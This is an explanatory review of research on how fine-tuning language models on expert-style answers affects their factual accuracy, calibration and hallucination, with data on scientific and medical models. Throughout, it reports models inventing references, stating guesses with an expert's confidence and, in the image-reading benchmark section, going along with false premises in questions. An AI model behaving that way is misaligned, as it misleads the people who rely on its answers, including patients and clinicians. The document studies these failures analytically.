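# How fine-tuning language models to sound like experts can make them less accurate

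## What expert style is and what factual reliability means

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions in a useful form. Fine-tuning for expertise uses examples such as medical, legal or scientific texts, answers in a specialist's voice, or step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model can sound more expert but make more errors, or sound more confident than its accuracy warrants. This does not always happen, and some specialist training makes models more accurate.

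An early example of the problem involved no particular profession. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups tried to match it cheaply by fine-tuning freely available models to reproduce its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether imitation worked that well in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned three open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 150 million tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text), mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

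Factual tests told a different story. Natural Questions is a benchmark of short factual questions about things that have Wikipedia entries. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the two larger open models scored as follows:

| Starting model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

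Broad imitation lowered the scores, but it also copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, LLaMA without imitation training also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT itself answered the same prompts again, it wrote a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning algorithm with the same overview, bullet points and closing summary as ChatGPT, but got the substance entirely wrong.

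Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the style had misled raters without specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but they never varied style on its own, and the imitation models had also become much better at following instructions, which raters are right to value. The models may also still have contained some of the facts they failed to give on Natural Questions. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops in score to a mismatch between conversational training data and tests that expect terse answers. The right-hand column of the table fits this reading, since those models were trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions with answers a few words long, so their training covered the format as well as the subject.

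Imitation has since become much better at passing on reasoning, while facts remain harder to transfer. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used random tables of digits as artificial facts, which a model could memorise but not work out. A stronger teacher model then corrected a student's own attempts, word by word. When the teacher had an extra skill, combining table entries in branching calculations, its students solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with under 1% for a control group. When the teacher had extra facts, its students answered only 13% of simple questions about them. This limit came largely from the training objective, which mainly penalised students for giving high probability to words the teacher rated unlikely. Penalising them instead for giving low probability to words the teacher rated likely restored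 much of the factual transfer. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. Learning from a teacher improved reasoning in a one-billion-parameter model already trained on four trillion tokens, but left it with fewer facts than ordinary next-word training did. When the student started from scratch, a moderate amount of the same teaching improved both reasoning and factual recall.

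### The three parts of expert style

Expert style is whatever makes an answer sound like a specialist's, whether or not the answer is right. It has three parts: vocabulary and tone, persona, and reasoning template.

Vocabulary is the easiest part of expert style to define. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on terms from patients' records, counts a term as medical jargon if a layperson would probably not understand it. Tone depends on using phrases such as "it is well established that" and leaving out "perhaps".

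A persona is the identity an answer seems to come from. Developers can give a model a cardiologist's persona by training it on example answers in a cardiologist's voice, or by starting the prompt with "You are a cardiologist." *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tests personas added to the prompt. This does not change the model's weights, so any change in accuracy comes from the persona and not from fine-tuning.

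The reasoning template is the layout of an argument: restate the problem, take the considerations in order, and conclude with "therefore". Models can learn it from examples that reach the wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 48,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, of which 22,222 ended correctly and 25,778 did not. Models fine-tuned only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the right ones. This doesn't show that content is irrelevant, because a solution with a wrong ending may contain many sound steps.

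The template is also useful. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares a model's word choices before and after training and finds that the superficial changes mostly affect words that organise the answer, such as "To" at the start or "Therefore" near the end. In its examples, the more orderly answers are also more often correct.

In real answers style and fact sit side by side in the same sentence. Suppose someone asks whether a patient with an eGFR of 25 should keep taking the diabetes drug metformin (eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood). In the invented answer below, italics mark style and bold marks the words on which a checkable claim turns:

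> *As a consultant nephrologist, I would approach this stepwise. First, renal function:* an eGFR of 25 is **stage 4** chronic kidney disease. *Second, drug safety: it is well established that* metformin is **contraindicated** below an eGFR of **30**. *Therefore, the appropriate course is unequivocally to* **stop** the drug.

The opening words establish the persona, "First", "Second" and "Therefore" form the template, and "well established" and "unequivocally" set the tone. "Contraindicated" is a specialist's word for "should not be used", and it also expresses the central claim. The answer is correct, but changing "30" to "15", "contraindicated below" to "safe above" and "stop" to "continue" would make it dangerous advice in the same style.

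### Why fine-tuning does not separate style from fact

The metformin threshold is an example of stored knowledge, a fact that a model can produce from its weights without looking anything up. Models acquire most of this knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage of next-word prediction. It is hard to establish whether a model has a given fact, because the model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each question in up to 30 equivalent ways and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version brings out the right answer. About ten versions are enough for fairly stable results. This standard is generous, since one success in ten is enough to pass. Fine-tuning calls for a stricter definition, in which a fact is known if the starting model produces it reliably across wordings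 and unknown otherwise.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, one token at a time. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the training answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in that answer, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ represents the model's weights. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the training answer, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3.

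The formula doesn't distinguish a fact like "30" from a flourish like "stepwise". The marked answer has 27 words in italics and five in bold. Assume for simplicity that each word is one token. If training raises the probability of every italic word from 0.5 to 0.9, the summed loss falls by 15.9. Raising the probability of every bold word from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 11.0, even though it makes a much larger difference to what the model can state correctly.

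Although the training loss weights every token equally, unexpected tokens change the model more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient on the target token's score as $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to that token. An unexpected number therefore produces a larger gradient than a stock phrase. The gradient doesn't depend on whether the token is true, so a false dose in the training data affects the model as strongly as an equally unexpected correct one.

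Real specialist text can be more lopsided than the metformin example. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that in a set of questions about housing law, citations took up 81% of the loss and answers 5%. When they gave answers, citations and surrounding prose equal shares of the loss, one model's ability to tell right answers from wrong rose from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So the share of the loss that falls on facts affects how well a model learns them. However, *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), which also divides training answers into task-solving tokens and style tokens, describes learning style as generally harmless when the starting model has had only pre-training.

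Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, usually using a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score new answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. Heimann and Jacob used LoRA in their experiments.

### Accuracy, hallucination and calibration

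Accuracy, the simplest measure of factual reliability, is the share of answers or individual claims that are right. It gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep guessing, because under most grading schemes a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by evidence. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hallucinations that conflict with real-world facts from those that depart from the user's instructions or text they supplied. The factual kind matters most for models meant to answer like experts.

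Researchers disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term only for confident errors, so a wrong answer phrased as "the cut-off may be 15, but please check" would be a mistake but not a hallucination. Kim and colleagues take the same view, but in their audit of conference papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

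Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. This can get worse while accuracy improves: a model that goes from 60% right at 60% confidence to 70% right at 95% confidence has become more accurate and more misleading. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as

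$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute the ECE, one sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. With only one bin, the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six of those are also right, the new bin has no gap and the ECE over all twenty answers falls to 0.15.

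ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and because it uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model's confidence is useful. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers to distrust. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Developers seldom publish even this basic figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

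### Certainty in words and certainty in probabilities

Calculating an ECE requires a confidence score for every answer, which can come from the answer's wording or from the model's probabilities. Linguistic certainty is how sure the wording sounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to modal verbs, adverbs and similar cues, as in the difference between "may be contraindicated" and "is unequivocally contraindicated". Internal certainty is the probability the model assigns to the words it produces, which readers normally don't see.

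Expert style and factual reliability are only loosely connected. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how confident 30 models said they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probabilities behind their answers to multiple-choice and similar questions. Within a given task and model, the average correlation was 0.135, close to none. The stated confidence of models fine-tuned to follow instructions had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.287, against 0.191 for models with pre-training only. These figures bear on expert style only indirectly, because a confidence score given on request is not quite the same as an assured tone.

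Internal certainty isn't a pure measure of truth either. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds that, across five models, average certainty is higher on punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits than on ordinary words, and higher on the later fragments of a word than on its first. The average certainty of a whole answer therefore depends partly on the kinds of tokens it contains. A model that has learned to use numbered lists and long technical terms could score as more certain for that reason alone.

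## How specialist models compare with the models they were made from

The most direct way to learn how specialist training changes a model is to give the same prompts to the specialist model and the model it was made from. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, did this for seven scientific models and found them, as a group, less reliable than general models on every measure of factual support. Results for medical models are more mixed, and many of them became clearly better at exam questions. In both fields, results vary so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

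### Seven scientific models and their starting models

Abu Ahmad and colleagues built SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 prompts, with 500 for each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt names a concept, such as flexible electronics or the gig economy. In the first four fields, the concepts come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and in the humanities they come from articles in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The model writes a 200-word paragraph about the concept without any supplied text, then lists references that support the paragraph.

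Two of the five measures split the paragraph into single claims and check each one against a source. OpenFActScore uses the survey paper or encyclopedia article behind the prompt, and VeriScore uses Google search results. An unsupported claim may still be true, since no survey paper contains every true statement about its subject. Both measures also agreed only loosely with human judges. For linguistic certainty, a program rates how sure each sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6. Internal certainty is the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote, so values closer to zero mean more certainty.

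The fifth measure, CiteVal, scores the references. If a model gives $n$ references and $v$ of them exist in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, then

$$\text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{5},\, 1\right)$$

The 5 is the median number of references across all models and prompts. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57. One that gives ten, half of them invented, scores 0.67. So a low score can mean that a model invents references or gives few of them.

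The table compares all the scientific models with all the open general models in the study. The scores are medians.

| Measure | General models | Scientific models | Cohen's d (size of difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in survey papers | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Support in web search | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Valid references (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Linguistic certainty | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
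| Internal certainty | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen answer from a general model beats one from a scientific model about 54% of the time, and a d of 0.36 means 60%. All five differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 answers per model, even very small differences would be. The rise in linguistic certainty is 0.03 points on a six-point scale, too small for a reader to notice. The result for references is more striking, because at least half of the scientific models' answers contained no valid reference.

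The group comparison isn't fully matched either. Its nine general models include two Llama 2 chat models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not pair with any scientific model in their tests. These two are among the three most internally certain models in the study. Averaged over models, the gap in internal certainty is 0.032 with them and 0.013 without them.

The seven pairs give a cleaner comparison. Each cell below shows the starting model's mean score, followed by that of the specialist model.

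| Starting model → specialist model | Support in survey papers | Valid references | Linguistic certainty | Internal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.765 → 4.821 | −0.166 → −0.228 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.793 → 4.802 | −0.205 → −0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.787 → 4.793 | −0.360 → −0.374 |
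| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.782 → 4.747 | −0.116 → −0.173 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.807 → 4.791 | −0.114 → −0.105 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.850 → 4.912 | −0.097 → −0.141 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.833 → 4.853 | −0.149 → −0.108 |

The most consistent finding is that valid references fell in all seven pairs. Some of the fall comes from specialist models giving fewer references. SciTulu 70B gave about two per answer, while its starting model gave five. But SciLitLLM 14B gave almost as many as Qwen2.5 14B (5.5 and 5.7) and still scored lower, so giving fewer references can't explain every case.

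Support in survey papers fell by between 0.022 and 0.066 in five pairs. It barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs, falling by 0.001 for SciTulu 70B and rising by 0.005 for the smaller model. Differences in answer length make the five larger drops harder to interpret. SciLitLLM 7B wrote only 112 words on average, against 136 for its starting model, and the score penalises short answers. S1-Base 32B wrote more than its starting model and made about 30 claims per paragraph instead of 25. That works out to roughly two more supported claims and three more unsupported ones.

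The comparison also depends on the source of evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran the web-search measure on only three of the pairs because of its cost. From base model to specialist, the score fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for SciLitLLM 7B and from 0.662 to 0.653 for SciTulu 70B, but rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for OpenScholar. The same OpenScholar paragraphs had scored lower than the base model's when checked against survey papers. They attribute the rise to OpenScholar's design, which is meant to work with retrieved papers.

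The study's best-known conclusion is that scientific models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive". Only three of the seven pairs show both changes, and in one of them, OpenScholar, the rise in linguistic certainty is not statistically significant. The two clear cases are SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B. Both SciLitLLM models became less assertive in their wording.

Internal certainty fell in all four specialist models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger ones. Some of these changes were very large. Certainty fell by a d of 1.80 in S1-Base 8B and rose by a d of 1.44 in S1-Base 32B, although their developers list the same kinds of training data for both. The group figure of 0.36 averages these opposite changes, so it gives the wrong direction for all three larger models. Seven pairs are too few to establish that size is the cause.

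Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models pick up the assertive manner of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. Their experiment can't test this, because they compared finished models whose training they did not control. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had more next-word training on textbooks and papers, followed by supervised fine-tuning. SciTulu and OpenScholar had only the fine-tuning, and SciTulu's examples included the general-purpose mixture used for Tulu 2. The four models with the extra next-word training lost the most survey-paper support, between 0.052 and 0.066. This is only weak evidence that training on a large body of new text did more damage than copying the style of expert answers, because the models also differ in starting point, data quality and amount of fine-tuning.

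### Medical models on exams and hospital records

The strongest evidence that specialist training can raise accuracy comes from medicine. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with the models they were made from. It used eight existing benchmarks, most of which consist of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Twelve of the 13 medical models scored higher than their starting models, with relative gains of 4% to 19%. MedGemma 4B gained 17%, and BioMed-R1 8B gained 19%.

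ClinicalGPT-R1 was the only model that got worse, by 20%, but its published weights seem to be faulty. When Ren and colleagues asked it how to stop a cough, it repeated its advice several times and then moved on to questions about cell biology and the algebra of sets. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of medical training.

One likely reason for the gains is that the training resembled the tests. AlphaMed, which gained 15%, was trained on multiple-choice medical questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. BioMed-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike the loss in supervised fine-tuning, this reward depends on whether the answer is right. Training on multiple-choice questions also gives a model practice at choosing among options, which is quite different from writing a paragraph from memory.

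Ren and colleagues then built MR-Bench, a test less like an exam, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions in four periods. In one task, the model sees a patient's diagnoses, history and part of the prescription list, and picks the missing drugs from eight options, some of which interact dangerously with the right answer. In the other, it picks the procedures the patient needed. The table shows how five of the medical models did on the old benchmarks and on the new one.

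| Starting model → medical model | Average on eight existing benchmarks | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 0.440 → 0.516 | 0.371 → 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → m1 7B | 0.546 → 0.598 | 0.404 → 0.391 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 0.546 → 0.584 | 0.404 → 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 0.515 → 0.578 | 0.285 → 0.373 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → BioMed-R1 8B | 0.515 → 0.613 | 0.285 → 0.397 |

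MedGemma's gain turned into a loss of 27%, most of it on the procedures task. All nine medical models made from Llama improved, by 23% to 52%. The two HuatuoGPT-o1 models, which share a training method, help to explain the difference. The method raised Llama's score by 31% and Qwen's by 1.5%. Llama started far lower, so it had more room to improve. Even the best medical model made from it, MedS³ 8B, scored 0.433, about the same as Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.436 with no medical fine-tuning.

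The choice of prompts may have favored the medical models. Ren and colleagues gave all the general models one standard prompt, but for medical models whose developers had published test code, they used the prompts in that code. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better-fitting prompts. This is unlikely to account for gains of 40% or 50%, but it could matter for the smaller gains.

A correct exam answer may also depend on familiar wording. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 medical questions and generated ten rewordings of each, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering a sentence. Automatic checks and a clinician's review left 1,761 rewordings that kept the original meaning. The researchers then measured how often a rewording changed a model's answer in seven pairs of models,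 each made up of a general model and a medical model of the same family and size.

Medical training made almost no difference to how often the models changed their answers. Across seven pairs of models and two sets of questions, only one of the 14 comparisons was statistically significant. In that comparison, MedQwen2.5 7B changed its answers 5 percentage points more often than Qwen2.5 7B. With 14 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about half the time.

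On the original wording, the specialist models were sometimes more accurate than the general ones and sometimes less. On 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark modelled on the US medical licensing exam, Qwen3 8B got 56% right and its biomedical version got 72%. BioMistral got 36%, slightly below Mistral's 38%, and MediChat got 44%, far below Llama 3.1 8B's 66%. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that MediChat lost some of its general reasoning ability during medical training. But judging by its name, MediChat was made from the earlier Llama 3, so part of the gap may come from differences between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

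The same experiment gives some of the best evidence against the idea that specialist training always makes models overconfident. Alkaeed and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, which is a form of internal certainty. On the MedQA questions the results were:

| General model → medical model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral 7B | 38% → 36% | 91% → 58% |
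| Qwen2.5 7B → MedQwen2.5 7B | 49% → 52% | 89% → 60% |
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3 8B Biomedical | 56% → 72% | 69% → 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → MedLLaMA3 8B | 66% → 51% | 62% → 70% |

In the first three pairs, the medical model's confidence matches its accuracy much better. MedQwen2.5 is overconfident by 8 points, compared with 40 for the model it is paired with. Only MedLLaMA3 is both more confident and less accurate than its counterpart, and the doubt about the starting model applies to it too. These figures are averages over 100 questions, and Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form to save memory, so small differences mean little. The figures also don't measure linguistic certainty.

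### Comparisons with unrelated models

Many other studies compare medical models with general models they did not come from. In these comparisons, differences in age, size and original training can affect the results more than the medical fine-tuning does. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that recent general models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to resist hallucination well on a medical benchmark, while older models, including medical ones, often had low baseline resistance. But the medical models they name, Meditron and MedAlpaca, were small and came out in 2023, before the general models that beat them.

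MedAlpaca beat a general model of its own size and period, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on every clinical reasoning dataset in *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024). Medical models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same against Llama 2 models of their sizes. But *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated starting models and partly to training on published papers instead of patient records.

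Newer medical models perform better. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on 3,076 medical questions, and the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma outscored Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, two larger general models. It is therefore a capable medical model for its size, but the comparison can't show how much of its ability came from medical training.

Comparing models of the same size helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) gave image-reading models 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue samples. At 7 billion parameters, the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 got 40.3% right and the medical LLaVA-Med got 7.5%. At 4 billion, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL got 64.2% and the medical MedGemma got 27.0%.

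These gaps are very large, and most of them come from trick questions. Three quarters of the benchmark checks whether a model objects when a question doesn't match the image, rests on a false assumption or suggests a wrong answer. On plain questions about the image, MedGemma got 51.2% right and Qwen3-VL 64.8%. On questions with a false assumption, MedGemma got 2.4% and Qwen3-VL 74.8%. A medical assistant that accepts whatever the questioner assumes would be dangerous. It is less clear that medical fine-tuning caused this weakness, because MedGemma comes from Gemma 3, which Cao and Peng did not test, and the small general model Qwen2-VL 2B did even worse than MedGemma overall, at 21.7%. These pairs therefore can't establish Cao and Peng's claim that medical fine-tuning is "an illusion of progress".

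Comparisons with commercial medical tools are even less controlled, because products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are more than fine-tuned models and have access to medical literature and guidelines. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general models did better than such tools. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2026, which compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

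The general models did better in all three parts of the study. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In realistic healthcare conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, while the two specialist products scored 62.6% and 61.3%. On 100 questions that clinicians had asked in their work, physicians rated the general models' answers higher for accuracy, completeness and clarity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. However, one reviewer of the study's first version saw "fundamental flaws" in its design, evaluation and conclusions, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

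Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They asked 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten OpenEvidence in the other study, won and lost about equally often, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 percentage points lower than its loss rate.

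The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform and the company sent out the surveys, which may have favoured its product. Its lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from an independent benchmark. The physicians spent a median of only about two minutes on each comparison, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there are few independent evaluations of such tools and little data on whether they help patients. A more basic problem for judging the effect of specialist training is that neither study tested the model underneath OpenEvidence on its own, so the results can't separate the effect of any medical training from that of the literature search.

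## How copying answers beyond a model's knowledge teaches it to guess

Comparing finished models can't show which part of the training made a model less reliable. One explanation, which predates ChatGPT, is that the experts who write training answers include some facts the model doesn't know. A model that learns to reproduce these answers may learn to give a plausible name or number where an expert would give a real one.

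Leo Gao set out the argument in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a system to copy human experts, as in supervised fine-tuning on their answers. Experts act on information that the model may not have. The model guesses what is missing and then continues as confidently as the experts did. Gao also described the reverse case, in which a model copies someone less well informed and appears less knowledgeable than it is.

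John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he likened a model's stored knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers off the graph. Suppose the training data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from its knowledge. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", a model that doesn't have that fact learns to answer anyway. Both answers are correct, and the people who write them usually can't tell which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem in small models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

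The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument at greater length that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He explained that a model trained on a fact it doesn't know may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of making things up. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, because it can penalise invented answers.

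### What the loss rewards in an expert answer

The loss in supervised fine-tuning, which penalises low probability on the words of the training answer, makes the argument easy to check. Take an invented answer about an invented drug: "Give 12 mg of tervadine twice daily (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019)." The model has never met the drug or the paper. Suppose that, after the word "Give", it assigns a probability of 20% to an exact dose and 80% to vaguer wording, and that it considers 20 doses equally likely. The right dose then has a probability of 1%. After thousands of training answers with an exact dose in this position, the model puts all its probability on exact doses, and the right one rises to 5%. The loss on that word changes as follows:

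$$-\ln\left(0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{20}\right) \approx 4.6 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\ln\left(1 \times \tfrac{1}{20}\right) \approx 3.0$$

The loss has fallen by about a third, although the model has learned nothing about tervadine. The model can remove the rest only by memorising the dose, which helps with this drug alone. The same is true of the surnames and the year. Admitting ignorance would increase the loss, because the expert never wrote "I'm not sure of the dose" and any probability the model gives those words leaves less for the doses.

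A model trained this way would write references that look right but don't exist. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found a fall in valid references in all seven of their scientific models, which fits this explanation. But they didn't check which papers the starting models could already cite, so their results can't confirm it.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised objections within days. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so "Solo" could become a new stored fact, as it would in pre-training. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. In that paper, models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than their starting models. Goldberg's argument is compatible with this result because it covers only questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge. Fine-tuning could still reduce invention in other tasks, such as summarising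 a text. But neither side had an experiment that separated training facts the model already had from those it lacked.

### Sorting facts by what the model already has

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with pre-training only, and short questions based on the database Wikidata. To find out whether the model had a fact, they put the question to it in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, which made 170 answers per question. Their method, SliCK, sorts facts into four categories:

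| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All 10 most probable answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of the 10 are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the 10 is right, but at least one of the 160 random answers is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

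Gekhman and colleagues count the first three categories as known, so a question qualifies even if the model gets it right only once in 170 tries. But the "unknown" label is fairly reliable, since even after fine-tuning, their models got no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained the model for 50 passes through the data, long enough for it to reproduce every training answer. No person, place or work in the test questions appeared in the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before. A drop in test accuracy therefore mostly meant that the model was failing questions it could previously answer. They define hallucination as this kind of error, whether or not the answer sounds confident.

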